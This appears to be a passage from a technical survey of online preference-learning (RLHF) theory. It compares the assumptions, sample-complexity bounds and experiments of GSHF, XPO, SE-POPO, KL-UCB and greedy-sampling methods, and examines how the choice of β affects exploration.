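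XPO's pairwise preference model raises a separate problem. It takes both responses as input together, so its preferences need not be consistent with any reward function. Under Bradley–Terry, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, then A must beat C 69% of the time. A pairwise model can instead assign A a 50% chance of beating C, or even less. Xie and colleagues leave general preference models of this kind to future work.

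### Reward range and the factor e^(2R)

Labels give information about win probabilities, but regret is measured in rewards, so the proof must convert errors in win probability into errors in reward. The sigmoid that maps the reward gap to a win probability flattens as the gap grows. At a gap of z its slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), and a small error in the win probability is multiplied by 1/slope when converted to an error in the reward gap. This multiplier is 4 for equally good responses and grows roughly like e^z. XPO's bound on the shortfall contains e^(2R), where R is the range of the rewards.

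| R | Chance that the best response beats the worst | 1/slope at a gap of R | e^(2R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 485 million |

GSHF's sample complexity contains a similar factor, 1/γ², which is about e^(2B) for large B. Rescaling the rewards does not remove this factor, because the Bradley–Terry formula fixes their unit. A reward gap of 1 always means the better response is preferred 73% of the time.

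Xiong and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures. They report that human annotators agree about 70% of the time. But if two annotators share one reward and label independently, they agree only 61% of the time even at a reward gap of 1, the largest the assumption allows. Agreement of 70% corresponds to a typical gap of about 1.5. The gold rewards in their experiments, which come from UltraRM, also span more than one unit, since the hybrid GSHF model's average is 2.67 above the starting model's. Chen and colleagues point to questions with a single correct answer, where annotators almost always prefer that answer and the reward range R must therefore be large. Deterministic labels correspond to the limit of infinite R.

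### How SE-POPO avoids the exponential factor

The exponential conversion is only necessary when the learner compares responses of very different quality. Suppose the reference policy's response has reward 0 and two candidates have rewards 5 and 6. The candidates beat the reference response 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, so telling them apart with 95% confidence takes about 2,800 comparisons with the reference response, but only about 10 if they are compared directly. Li and Yan's lower bound for XPO relies on the same difficulty, which they address by letting the comparison policy improve along with the learner.

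SE-POPO, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, also improves the comparison policy, but in stages. It divides training into about R intervals. Within each interval, a fixed policy called the sampler provides the second response, and the learner runs a subroutine called POPO. This minimises the DPO loss minus α times the predicted probability that the new policy beats the sampler. The bonus is therefore optimistic about a win probability, whereas XPO and VPO are optimistic about reward. If the learner also counts regret in win probabilities, it needs no conversion to rewards. POPO's regret over T rounds is of order

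√(dT log(T/d) log(N/δ)) + βT · K,

where d is the number of features and K is the KL divergence from the reference policy to the policy with the highest reward. R doesn't appear.

The final result must still concern rewards, so Lemma 4.1 converts win probabilities back into rewards. If a response's reward is at most 1 above that of the sampler's response, its shortfall in reward from the best possible response is at most 20R times its shortfall in win probability against the sampler. Such a response beats the sampler at most 73% of the time. If the best response wins more than 80% of the time, the two win probabilities differ by at least 0.05, and 20R × 0.05 = R covers any possible shortfall in reward. If the best response wins less often, either the win probabilities still differ by 0.05 or all the reward gaps are small, where the sigmoid is steep enough for the bound to hold.

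The lemma is useful only once the sampler is good, and the reference policy may be as much as R below the best response in reward. But a poor sampler is easy to improve on, because the best response beats it almost every time. POPO must produce a policy with nearly the same win rate, which is possible only if that policy is better than the sampler by a constant amount. This policy then becomes the next sampler. With R = 5, the guaranteed gap to the best response falls from 5 to 4, then 3, 2 and 1, on all but a small share of prompts. The last run of POPO uses the policy with a gap of 1 as its sampler.

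The theorem requires on the order of d · R⁷ · log(N/δ) / ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed number of comparisons, the shortfall therefore grows as R^3.5, a factor of about 280 at R = 5 and 3,200 at R = 10. XPO's factor is about 22,000 at R = 5 and 485 million at R = 10.

Chen and colleagues remove the exponential dependence on reward range but keep most of the other assumptions. Labels must be random Bradley–Terry draws, and the class must contain the true reward. The learner must maximize POPO's objective exactly in every round, because the proof compares the objective's value at the learner's solution with its value at the true reward. The main theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in d known features of the prompt and both responses. A reward that is linear in a few features does not give win probabilities linear in the same features, so this d can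 be much larger than GSHF's. An extension replaces d with a more general coefficient.

β must also shrink faster than 1/√T. With 10,000 rounds it would have to be below about 0.01, but the experiments use 0.1. The bound on the final shortfall includes a term of order β · R³ · K. At β = 0.1 and R = 5, this term is 12.5 for each nat of K, so the bound exceeds the whole reward range once K passes 0.4 nats. K is probably far larger than that, because without a KL penalty the best policy always gives the single best response.

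### SE-POPO's experiments

Chen and colleagues simplified POPO when they implemented it. Part of its bonus depends on fresh responses from the policy being trained, which they found too slow to generate, so they dropped that part. The remaining bonus lowers the probability of the sampler's responses, as XPO's bonus does for reference responses. They prove that this simplification changes the bonus by at most β/2 times a KL divergence, which is small only if β is small. They ran three rounds instead of R intervals of many rounds each, used the current policy as the sampler throughout, and replaced the reference policy with the latest model after each round.

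All three methods in the comparison started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used the same reward model as the annotator.

| After three rounds | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, held-out prompts | 72.37 | 73.01 | 73.33 |
| Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts, training annotator | 91.30 | 91.80 | 92.42 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 36.10 | 38.23 | 40.12 |
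| MT-Bench | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |
| Mean response length | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO ranks first on every quality measure, but its lead over XPO is only 0.3 points on held-out prompts. Its lead is larger on AlpacaEval 2, but Chen and colleagues chose the bonus weights of XPO and SE-POPO by their performance on AlpacaEval, trying five values in the first round. DPO has no such weight to tune. Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs. None of the comparisons varies the reward range, so the experiment does not test the improvement stated in the theorem.

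A separate ablation tests the reasoning about samplers more directly by comparing two ways of choosing pairs in iterative DPO without a bonus. The third-round model beat the starting model 91.2% of the time when both responses came from the current policy, and 89.4% when one came from the initial model. The reward figures for that round favor the second method, but two entries are probably swapped, because they contradict both the text and the main results, where ordinary iterative DPO has the higher reward. The ablation supports the view that comparisons with the reference policy become uninformative.

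### Fixed features and changing networks

GSHF measures uncertainty with the matrix M, which makes sense only if the d features of the linear reward stay fixed throughout training. The bound on how often a learner can encounter highly uncertain pairs also depends on the features staying fixed.

A neural reward model ends in a linear layer, which multiplies the network's last hidden vector by a set of weights. If the learner trained only that layer, the hidden vector would serve as φ(x, a) and the assumption about fixed features would hold. But the experiments train the whole network, so every update also changes the hidden vectors. In the earlier example with politeness and accuracy, M had an entry of 4 for accuracy, and the uncertainty about it was 0.5. If fine-tuning gives accuracy in computer code its own feature, and no past comparison involved code, the entry for the new feature is 1.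 The uncertainty about coding answers then rises from 0.5 to 1 without any new evidence, which cannot happen when the features are fixed.

Fine-tuning with a small learning rate may change the weights so little that the reward is almost linear in the change. The features are then the network's nearly fixed gradients with respect to its weights. But the feature dimension d becomes the number of weights, so for a model with 7 billion weights, the d² in GSHF's sample complexity is about 5 × 10¹⁹. Xiong and colleagues say that the analysis readily extends to general function classes with standard complexity measures. These measures are small when the class has a low-rank structure, in which a limited number of comparisons determines the rest. The extension assumes that fine-tuned language models have such a structure, which they may well have.

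### Realizability and bounded density ratios

XPO's theorem requires the policy class to contain the optimal policy π⋆ (policy realizability), but it doesn't need features. The proof relies on the chosen policy doing at least as well as π⋆ on the training objective in every round, so π⋆ must be in the class. Xie and colleagues call this a minimal assumption and note that it amounts to realizability of the reward, because the Gibbs formula links the optimal policy to the reward.

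If the policy class only nearly contains the optimal policy, the resulting error affects the proof in the same way as the optimisation error in the previous section. Suppose the best available policy implies reward differences that are wrong by 0.01. For responses of similar quality, this raises the average DPO loss by about 0.01²/8, or 0.0000125. At XPO's largest experimental weight, where the multiplier is 10,000, this adds about 0.12 to the bound, so even very accurate rewards can leave the guarantee noticeably weaker. The planning section compares the two training methods when the reward and policy classes differ in capacity.

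XPO also assumes bounded density ratios, meaning that log(π / π₀) lies between −V/β and V/β for every policy in the class and every response. This bounds the rewards that the policies imply, and therefore the errors in those rewards. In GSHF the bound follows from the policy class, which contains only Gibbs policies of bounded rewards, but a neural network has no built-in limit. With V = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 10 nats for the whole response, or an average of 0.05 nats per token over 200 tokens.

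Xiong and colleagues cite PPO training runs in which the KL divergence from the initial model exceeded 25. Because this divergence is an average of log(π / π₀), V would be at least 2.5 at β = 0.1. If fine-tuning moved each of 200 token log-probabilities by 0.5 in the same direction, V would be 10. XPO's bound contains V + R, so with R = 1 it would be 5.5 times as large at V = 10 as at V = 1. A developer can measure the largest ratio among sampled responses, but the assumption also covers responses that nobody has sampled.

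### Coverability

The learner measures its errors on responses from past policies, but its next policy may produce different ones. XPO's proof uses coverability to limit how often this can happen. The coverability coefficient C is the smallest number for which a single distribution μ gives every response at least 1/C of the probability that any policy in the class gives it. If such a μ exists, the policies cannot keep moving to new responses for long, because μ's probabilities sum to one.

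For a single prompt, C is the sum over all responses of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives to that response. If the class contains only the toy case's reference and Gibbs policies, C is 0.45 for A plus 0.90 for B, or 1.35. If it contains every possible policy on two responses, C is 2. For a language model, computing C would require summing over all texts and searching all settings of the weights for each one, and neither is feasible. The developer could estimate the sum for a few saved checkpoints, but the theorem concerns every policy that training could have selected.

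Xie and colleagues give two general upper bounds. The first is the number of possible responses, which is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for responses of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000. The second follows from the bounded density ratios and is of order e^(V/β), or about 22,000 at V = 1 and β = 0.1. They expect the true value to be much smaller when the policies in the class are strongly correlated.

This expectation conflicts with the flexibility that makes large networks attractive. Suppose fine-tuning can raise the probability of any chosen response up to the permitted limit, as it can when a network memorises a text. If individual responses are rare enough, every term in the sum then reaches e^(V/β) times the reference probability. The reference probabilities add up to one, so C is e^(V/β), which brings back the exponential dependence on 1/β that XPO was designed to avoid. A class flexible enough to make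 realizability plausible may therefore have a coverability coefficient too large for the bound to be useful. In an appendix, Xie and colleagues replace C with a finer coefficient that also accounts for how errors on different responses are related. This coefficient could be much smaller for a network that generalises well, but it is no easier to compute.

### Standard assumptions as a guide to design

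Xie and colleagues call their statistical assumptions standard and say that some condition like coverability is necessary for reinforcement learning with general function classes. Xiong and colleagues say that the linear model is enough to illustrate their ideas and that the algorithm applies more generally. On this view, the theorems are meant to identify good algorithms under simplified conditions that networks should not be expected to satisfy exactly.

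Large values of R, V and C only loosen a bound. These constants are finite in any problem with bounded rewards and probability ratios, so the theorem still holds, although its guarantee may be weaker than the trivial bound. The theorems do not apply, however, if realizability fails, if labels are not drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model, or if the features change during training. A proof could allow for small departures from realizability or from the label model by adding an error term, but deterministic labels and features that change substantially during training are too large a departure for that.

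The defence works better for some design choices than for others. The advice to compare responses of similar quality depends only on labels becoming predictable as the quality gap grows. It doesn't need linear features or a small C, and SE-POPO's ablation gives it some support. GSHF's enhancer, by contrast, needs the matrix M to determine which direction to explore, so the theory can't guide it without fixed features. The theory suggests a form for the exploration bonus but gives little guidance on its size, because the recommended α depends on the unknown C. When Chen and colleagues tuned XPO on their own data, they chose an initial weight of 0.001, a hundred times the one in XPO's original experiment.

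## Number of rounds, amount of data and choice of the final model

The theorems also set how much data the learner must collect and how often it must update its policy. For GSHF with an enhancer, Theorem 3 of Xiong and colleagues uses batches of m = d/(γ²ε²) comparisons and T rounds, where T is the smallest whole number that satisfies T ≥ d log T. Taken literally, this gives T = 1, because log 1 = 0, but the proof needs the larger solution.

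For example, if d = 4,096 (the width of the last hidden layer in Mistral 7B), B = 1 and ε = 0.1, then γ is about 0.197, and the formulas give 10.6 million comparisons per round for about 44,000 rounds. At the weekly pace of the Claude and Llama 2 developers, these rounds would take about 840 years. The theorem omits constants and logarithmic factors, so these numbers indicate only the scale.

| | Comparisons per round | Rounds | Total |
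|---|---|---|---|
| GSHF's theorem, d = 10 | 26,000 | 36 | 930,000 |
| GSHF's theorem, d = 4,096 | 10.6 million | 44,000 | 460 billion |
| GSHF experiment, 3-billion-parameter model | about 26,000 | 3 | 77,000 |
| GSHF experiment, 7-billion-parameter model | about 20,000 | 3 | about 60,000 |
| XPO experiment | about 20,000 | 3 | about 60,000 |

The smaller GSHF experiment used the hybrid variant, whose theorem has the same requirement on T. The theorem also assumes that the existing dataset is comparable in size to the data collected during training. The experiment roughly satisfies this assumption, since its existing dataset was about half as large as the new one.

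XPO's prompts and training pipeline come from *RLHF Workflow* (2024), in which Dong and colleagues also ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. They report generating 16 responses per prompt, twice the number that Xie and colleagues attribute to them. This gives 960,000 responses in total, but only one comparison per prompt, because they paired the best response with the worst.

XPO's theorem leaves a similar gap. With V = R = 1, a logarithmic term of 100 and the most favourable coverability coefficient, C = 1, its bound on the shortfall is about 6.6 after 60,000 comparisons, although rewards span only one unit. The bound falls to 0.1 after about 930 million comparisons. The value of 100 is also favourable, because counting every setting of 8 billion 16-bit weights would give a log|Π| of about 89 billion.

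These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the experiments had too little data. Suppose the comparisons cover all 4,096 feature directions equally and the paired responses are of similar quality. Ordinary logistic regression then estimates the reward difference of a typical pair to within about 0.1 after 1.6 million comparisons, close to the 1.4 million collected for Llama 2. After 60,000 comparisons, the typical error is about 0.5. The theorem requires far more comparisons because its bound must hold even for the pairs on which the reward model is most wrong, and a policy trained against that model tends to produce such pairs.

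### Regret over three rounds

A regret bound limits how total loss grows over many rounds, so it can rule out very little after three. In the toy case, a learner that never leaves the reference policy loses a total of 0.09 over three rounds, while a √T bound with a constant of one allows 1.73. That learner would stay within the bound for about 1,200 rounds without any training.

The bounds for these algorithms have much larger constants. XPO's theorem counts one comparison per round, and at T = 3 its formula gives a shortfall of about 94 with the values above. Xiong and colleagues prove a regret bound for a version of GSHF that also collects one comparison per round. The bound is of order (d/γ)·√T, up to logarithmic factors, and covers the enhancer's responses as well as the main agent's. For d = 4,096, it improves on the trivial bound only after more than 430 million rounds. Any guarantee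 for a three-round experiment must therefore come from the size of the batches.

### Large batches in place of many rounds

Xie and colleagues say that XPO's guarantee still holds with fewer rounds and a larger batch in each, as in iterative DPO. They do not state a separate theorem for this case, but their proof suggests how far the claim extends.

The proof has to control error from two sources: label noise and unfamiliar responses, which the new policy gives often but earlier policies rarely gave. A larger batch reduces the error from label noise just as more rounds would. It helps much less with unfamiliar responses, because all its responses come from policies chosen before the batch began. Two steps of the proof together limit the total error from unfamiliar responses to 8CV over the whole run, whatever the batch size, or 8CV/T when averaged over T rounds.

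With C = 2 and V = 1, that average is 5.3 after three rounds, which is more than the reward range. Lowering it to 0.1 takes 160 rounds, or 8,000 if C = 100. When C is small, batching can therefore replace hundreds of millions of updates with perhaps a few hundred, but this argument gives no useful guarantee for three rounds.

GSHF's requirement on T has a similar origin. Let ψₜ be the uncertainty about the difference between the main agent and the enhancer in round t. The proof shows that

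Σₜ log(1 + ψₜ²) ≤ d log(1 + 4T/(λd)),

so at least one round has a ψₜ² no larger than the exponential of the right-hand side divided by T, minus one. For ten features and λ = 1, this limit is 12.9 after three rounds, 1.1 after 36 and 0.15 after 360. The first value is useless, because ψₜ² cannot exceed 4 in any case.

The batch size does not appear in the inequality. In the worst case, the two policies differ in only one feature direction per round, and a larger batch measures that direction more precisely without testing any other. Three rounds would then leave 4,093 of 4,096 directions untested. Real batches are probably much more varied, since they contain thousands of different prompts. If one batch tested every direction equally, one round would be enough, but the bound would still require about 43 billion comparisons.

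The two-stage guarantee of Zhao and colleagues fits these experiments better because it needs only two batches. It needs so few because it assumes that the reference policy already covers good responses. The main advantage claimed for XPO and for GSHF's enhancer is that they work without such coverage, so a developer who relies on the two-stage result to justify a three-round run gives up that advantage.

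One of the VPO experiments by Cen and colleagues is closer to the many short rounds in the theory. They trained a small PaLM 2 model for 5,000 steps, using AI feedback on the policy's own responses and a bonus weight that decreased in proportion to 1/√(1 + steps). But 5,000 steps is still far fewer than the tens of billions of rounds after which VPO's bound becomes informative.

### Selecting the final model

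Neither theorem guarantees that the last policy is good. GSHF's guarantee holds for the main agent from at least one round, and the algorithm outputs the main agent that performs best on a validation set. XPO returns the policy with the highest true objective, and Xie and colleagues say the learner can identify it using validation data.

The theorems do not count the labels needed to choose the final model, but the number is modest. The learner can estimate the KL penalty from the models' probabilities, so it needs labels only for the reward. A difference of 0.1 in expected reward changes the win rate by about 2.5 percentage points, which takes about 1,100 comparisons to detect with 95% confidence. In the linear model, GSHF could make this choice without labels. The learner computes Γ(enhancer), an upper bound on the main agent's shortfall, in every round, so the round with the smallest value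 is a safe choice. A neural reward model has no such bound to compute.

In the smaller GSHF experiment, Xiong and colleagues evaluated checkpoints every 400 training steps and ended each round's curve at the checkpoint with the highest gold reward. They used the same criterion for the DPO baseline. This is close to selecting by true value, because the gold reward model also provides the labels, but it leaves out the KL penalty. Among the introduction's three policies for the toy case, this criterion would choose the one that always answers A, which has the highest reward but the lowest objective. The budget of 77,000 labels does not include the scores used for selection.

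In the smaller experiment, the choice between rounds probably mattered little, because each round achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than the one before, which made the last round the best. In the larger experiment, Xiong and colleagues present the third-round model as the result of the three rounds, and it also had the highest length-controlled win rate. They still recommend early stopping and thorough validation, because a policy can learn to exploit the reward signal.

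Xie and colleagues present XPO's third-round model as the final one and describe no selection step. They report benchmark scores for every round, but these do not measure the KL-regularised objective, and the first-round model scored higher than the final one on grade-school maths. The theorem's bound applies to the average over the policies that collected data, which in this run were the reference policy and the models from the first two rounds. The algorithm may return the third-round model if it is better than these, but the bound does not rule out that it is worse.

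Cen and colleagues recorded win rates every 1,000 steps but compared VPO with online DPO at step 5,000. A stopping point fixed in advance avoids favouring the method with the luckiest checkpoint, but it may not return the best policy.

Selection by a strong reward model can take a substantial share of the computation. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), four rounds of the full training pipeline took about 35 hours on one GPU. Scoring the results every 300 steps on 2,000 evaluation examples took another 18 hours.

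### Earlier data and starting weights

In every round, both algorithms refit the model to all comparisons collected so far. The proofs depend on this because they bound the error on new responses by the error on earlier ones. A learner that trained only on the newest batch could lose accuracy on responses it had already tested, and its error would not shrink over the rounds.

In the toy case, suppose each round provides 100 comparisons between A and B. An estimate from one round has a standard error of 0.2. An error of that size moves the Gibbs policy's probability of A from 45% to either 10% or 86%. Refitting to three rounds of data lowers the standard error to 0.115 and narrows the range to 21% to 72%.

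Xiong and colleagues followed the theory here by training on all accumulated data in both GSHF experiments. In the smaller one, they also restarted from the initial model in each round. Xie and colleagues mainly followed a version of XPO that also accumulates comparisons, but they do not state in their implementation details which weights they started from in the second and third rounds.

In their iterative experiment, Cen and colleagues divided an existing dataset into four chunks, trained a DPO model on the first and used the other three for successive rounds. Each round started from the previous checkpoint. The current policy generated new answers to the prompts in that round's chunk, and a ranking model compared them with the two answers already in the dataset.

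With an exact oracle, the starting weights would matter only if several policies minimised the loss equally well. In practice they matter more, because a short training run stays near its starting point. Continuing from the last checkpoint therefore preserves some of the effect of earlier comparisons, even when the loss no longer includes them. This may work well, but the proofs don't cover it, because they define each policy only as the minimiser of a loss on the accumulated data.

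### Prompt sets

The theorems assume that each prompt is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and their guarantees are for average performance on that distribution. The experiments instead divide a finite collection of prompts between rounds. In the smaller GSHF experiment, Xiong and colleagues split about 75,000 prompts from the HH-RLHF dialogue dataset into three parts. XPO used a separate set of about 20,000 prompts in each round, taken from a collection that combines six sources, including UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and OpenOrca.

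Splitting the prompts across rounds is a minor departure from the proofs' assumptions if the split is random, since each part is then a sample from the same collection. Using new prompts in every round also prevents the learner from using its labels on the same few questions. The split would matter more if the rounds contained different kinds of prompt, such as conversation in the first and mathematics in the second, because past comparisons would then give little information about the next round's errors. If each of three rounds used an entirely separate kind of prompt, the coverability coefficient could triple, and each kind would get only one round of data.

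Xiong and colleagues deliberately filtered and extended the prompt set for their strongest model. This may be a sensible way to improve a chat model, but the theorem would then apply to the new mixture of prompts. It would not cover AlpacaEval's prompts unless they came from the same distribution.

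## Whether deliberate exploration is needed

The enhancer and the exploration bonus are both meant to find good responses that the current policy almost never gives. They are among the hardest steps to carry out on a real model, so it matters whether a learner can do without them. Theoretical results from 2024 to 2026 seem to conflict on this question, and differences in the size of β explain most of the conflict.

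### A case where passive exploration fails

Xie and colleagues prove in Proposition 2.1 that online DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy, can miss a good response for a number of rounds that grows exponentially in 1/β. Their example has no prompt and two responses, with rewards 1 and 1/2. The reference policy gives the better response with a probability of only exp(−1/(8β)). The learner chooses between the reference policy and the optimal one.

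The learner starts with the reference policy, so both samples are usually the worse response. The DPO loss on two identical responses is log 2 for every policy, so comparing them reveals nothing. The two policies therefore tie, and in the proof the learner breaks the tie in favour of the reference policy. It then samples from that policy again, usually with the same result. With probability at least 1/4, this continues for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, during which the policy stays at least 1/8 below the optimum.

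The result depends on how the learner breaks ties. If it chose at random, it would pick the optimal policy half the time and find the better response almost at once. But a network trained from the reference policy would naturally make the unfavourable choice, because a pair of identical responses gives zero gradient and so leaves the weights unchanged. XPO's bonus breaks the tie in favour of the optimal policy, however small α is, provided the learner minimises the loss exactly.

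At β = 0.05, the reference policy gives the better response 8% of the time, and the failure lasts about 6 rounds. At β = 0.01, it gives that response once in 268,000 samples, and the failure lasts about 134,000 rounds. The proposition requires β to be below log(2)/8, or about 0.087, so it does not cover the value of 0.1 used in the GSHF and XPO experiments. The proof holds for β up to about 0.18, but at 0.1 it covers only one round.

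These thresholds depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards and β by the same number leaves every Gibbs policy unchanged, so only the ratio of the reward gap to β matters. For a gap of Δ between the two responses, the failure lasts ½ · exp(Δ/(4β)) rounds. At β = 0.1, that is 6 rounds for a gap of 1, the largest that GSHF's theory allows; about 400 for a gap of 2.67, the average gain in gold reward in the smaller GSHF experiment; and 134,000 for a gap of 5. Each round here is a single comparison, so 60,000 comparisons would be too few only for gaps above about 4.7.

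### The role of β in exploration

The KL penalty limits how much a learner can lose by missing a rare response. If a response's reward is Δ higher than the alternatives', the optimal policy, which is the Gibbs policy, multiplies the response's odds under the reference policy by exp(Δ/β). Even the optimal policy will therefore rarely use such a response if the reference policy gives it much less often than once in exp(Δ/β) samples.

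A response might be better than the alternative by 0.5 but appear only once in 10,000 samples from the reference policy. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces it only 1.5% of the time, and a learner that never finds it loses about 0.001. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy produces it almost always, and a learner that never finds it loses 0.41. In either case, passive sampling needs about 5,000 comparisons to find it.

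Whether exploration is necessary therefore depends partly on what the KL penalty is for. If a developer wants the model to stay close to the reference policy, perhaps because the reward model is unreliable elsewhere, finding rare responses is mostly not a goal. A developer who mainly wants high reward needs a small β. For example, β must be below about 0.007 to keep the penalty on a one-in-a-million response below 0.1. Xie and colleagues have this second case in mind. They hope that feedback can take models beyond human abilities, and argue that passive sampling is unlikely to produce new and correct proofs.

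### Logarithmic regret with optimism

The KL penalty also makes learning faster once the relevant responses are in the data. With the penalty, a small error in the estimated reward causes a loss proportional to the error's square, whereas without it the loss can be about as large as the error. In the introduction's toy case, halving the overestimate of the reward difference from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the loss in the objective from 0.012 to 0.003. Estimation errors typically shrink like 1/√t after t comparisons, so the losses under the penalty shrink like 1/t, and their total over T comparisons is of order log T instead of √T.

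The group behind the two-stage guarantee used this property to remove that guarantee's coverage assumption. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, propose KL-UCB, which raises its reward estimates where they are uncertain and plays the Gibbs policy of the raised estimates. For rewards between 0 and 1, its regret is of order

(d/β) · log T · log N,

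where N is the number of candidate reward functions. Here d is the eluder dimension, which measures how often new responses can still surprise the learner. For linear rewards, d itself grows with log T, so the regret is closer to log² T.

This bound depends on 1/β, but not exponentially. With all other factors equal, it becomes tighter than a √T bound after about 8,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and after about 2 million at β = 0.01. It is therefore of little use when β must be very small.

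The result is also not evidence against exploration, because KL-UCB uses optimistic reward estimates. The proof bounds the loss in each round by the squared reward error on responses from a policy between the learner's and the optimal one, but the learner collects data from its own policy. Optimism lets Zhao and colleagues replace the intermediate policy with the learner's, so the bound depends on the error on responses from the same policy that generates the data.

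KL-UCB receives a noisy score for each response instead of a comparison. Zhao and colleagues say their results extend readily to preference feedback but do not prove it. Their comparison with earlier work attributes an extra factor of exp(1/β) to GSHF, but the exponential factor in GSHF's theorem, 1/γ², depends on the size of the reward parameters, not on β.

### Greedy sampling

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, obtain logarithmic regret without optimism. In each round, their learner fits a reward by maximum likelihood, computes the Gibbs policy for that reward, and samples one response from that policy and the other from the reference policy. They call this greedy sampling because the learner uses its reward estimate unchanged. With Bradley–Terry labels and exact optimisation, this is XPO without the bonus.

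The argument works because a Gibbs policy gives nonzero probability to every response that the reference policy can give. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lemma 1 shows that a Gibbs policy raises or lowers each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor of at most exp(1/β). The probabilities under any two Gibbs policies therefore differ by a factor of at most exp(2/β). The proof uses this factor to bound the reward error under the in-between policy by the error under the learner's policy, a step for which KL-UCB uses optimism.

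Theorem 2 bounds the regret at order exp(1/β) · d · log(NT/δ), assuming that the class contains the true reward. The proof in the appendix gives a larger factor, (4/β) · exp(2/β + 1). At β = 0.1, the theorem's factor is about 22,000 and the proof's is about 53 billion. Even the proof's factor is about five times too small, because the proof multiplies the squared error by 2e instead of (2e)² when it converts errors in win probability into errors in reward. The larger factors don't change how the bound grows with T, which is the paper's main claim, but they greatly delay the point at which the bound becomes useful. With d = 10 and a logarithmic term of 100, the proof's uncorrected bound is better than the trivial one only after about 53 trillion rounds.

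Wu and colleagues also cover preferences that no reward function can explain, such as those of the pairwise preference model in XPO's experiment. The target is then a Nash equilibrium, a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent when both policies have a KL penalty. The theorem again gives a factor of exp(1/β), and the leading term in the proof is (16/β³) · exp(9/β), which is about 2 × 10⁴³ at β = 0.1.

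Their offline theorem shows how little this kind of bound distinguishes between ways of collecting data. If all comparisons come from the reference policy, a single greedy fit is within ε of the optimum after

(6/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · log(N/δ) / ε

comparisons. The online bound requires more than this whenever d exceeds 1.5. So if the theory justifies dropping exploration, it equally justifies dropping online data collection, which clearly helped in the smaller GSHF experiment.

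The simulations use random prompt vectors with five features, six fixed actions and five repetitions. At β = 1, greedy sampling and two strengths of optimism had very similarly shaped regret curves, with greedy sampling's regret slightly higher in the long run, as the theory predicts. But passive sampling was very unlikely to fail in this setting. With the parameters as described, the rewards of the six actions typically span about two units, so at β = 1 the Gibbs policy changes no probability by more than a factor of about ten. Wu and colleagues also tried β = 1/2 and β = 1/3, but only for greedy sampling, so the simulations don't show whether optimism's advantage grows as β falls.

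### Regret for the top-ranked response

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that even logarithmic regret understates how well greedy methods learn. Regret under the KL penalty vanishes only when the learner has every probability right. Many applications use the reward model only to pick the best response. Kang therefore defines temperature-zero regret, the reward lost by always giving the response that the fitted model ranks first:

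E[r(x, a⋆) − r(x, â)],

where a⋆ is the truly best response to x and â is the one that the fitted reward ranks highest.

The toy case shows why this quantity can fall much faster. After 1,000 comparisons between A and B, the chance that B has won more often is below 0.1%, so the learner almost certainly ranks A first. The estimated reward difference still has a standard error of about 0.06, and this error lowers the KL-regularised objective by about 0.005 on average. With more comparisons, the chance of ranking B first falls exponentially, but the average loss in the objective falls only in inverse proportion to their number.

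Under Kang's conditions, the expected cumulative temperature-zero regret of greedy online learning stays below a fixed limit however long training continues. When comparisons are sampled from the reference policy, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons are enough to reach an expected loss of ε. The online guarantee also holds for online DPO with exact optimisation. In a simulation, cumulative temperature-zero regret levelled off even though the sampling policy remained random.

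The theorem requires the reward class to contain the true reward function and to be compact, so rewards are bounded and the class includes its limit points. It also requires a uniform margin, meaning that under every reward function in the class, the best response must beat all others by at least some fixed amount. Kang calls this condition mild because people may not reliably notice smaller differences. It is demanding for long texts, because changing a comma or swapping a word for a synonym usually leaves a response about equally good.

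The margin condition also conflicts with how networks represent rewards. Suppose two candidate rewards have different best responses, and the weights can move continuously from one candidate to the other. At some point between them, two responses must tie for best, which violates the condition. In a class of networks whose weights vary continuously within bounds, all candidates would therefore need to have the same best response, and the learner would have nothing to find out. The theorem can still apply to a class with gaps, such as a finite list of reward models. Weights stored in 16 bits form a finite list, but neighbouring settings differ so little that the margin would be tiny.

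Temperature-zero regret also measures performance on a different objective from the other theorems. In the toy case, always answering A has no temperature-zero regret, yet it is worse than not training under the KL-regularised objective. Finding the top-ranked text among all possible texts is also hard, and the search favours responses whose reward the model overestimates. The criterion is better suited to a reward model used to rank a short list of candidates than to one used to train a policy.

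### How the bounds fit together

This table compares the lower bound with the two upper bounds for rewards between 0 and 1. The last two columns give the factors in the regret bounds that depend on β, and omit the eluder dimension and the logarithms.

| β | Rounds of failure in Proposition 2.1 | Largest change in a probability, exp(1/β) | Factor with optimism | Factor in the proof for greedy sampling |
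|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2.7 | 1 | 80 |
| 0.1 | – | 22,000 | 10 | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.05 | 6 | 5 × 10⁸ | 20 | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 0.02 | 260 | 5 × 10²¹ | 50 | 1 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 100 | 8 × 10⁸⁹ |

Proposition 2.1 does not contradict the greedy bound. It describes an initial period in which a passive learner may find nothing. The greedy bound is too large to be informative about that period and becomes informative only long afterwards, when passive sampling has found every response that matters.

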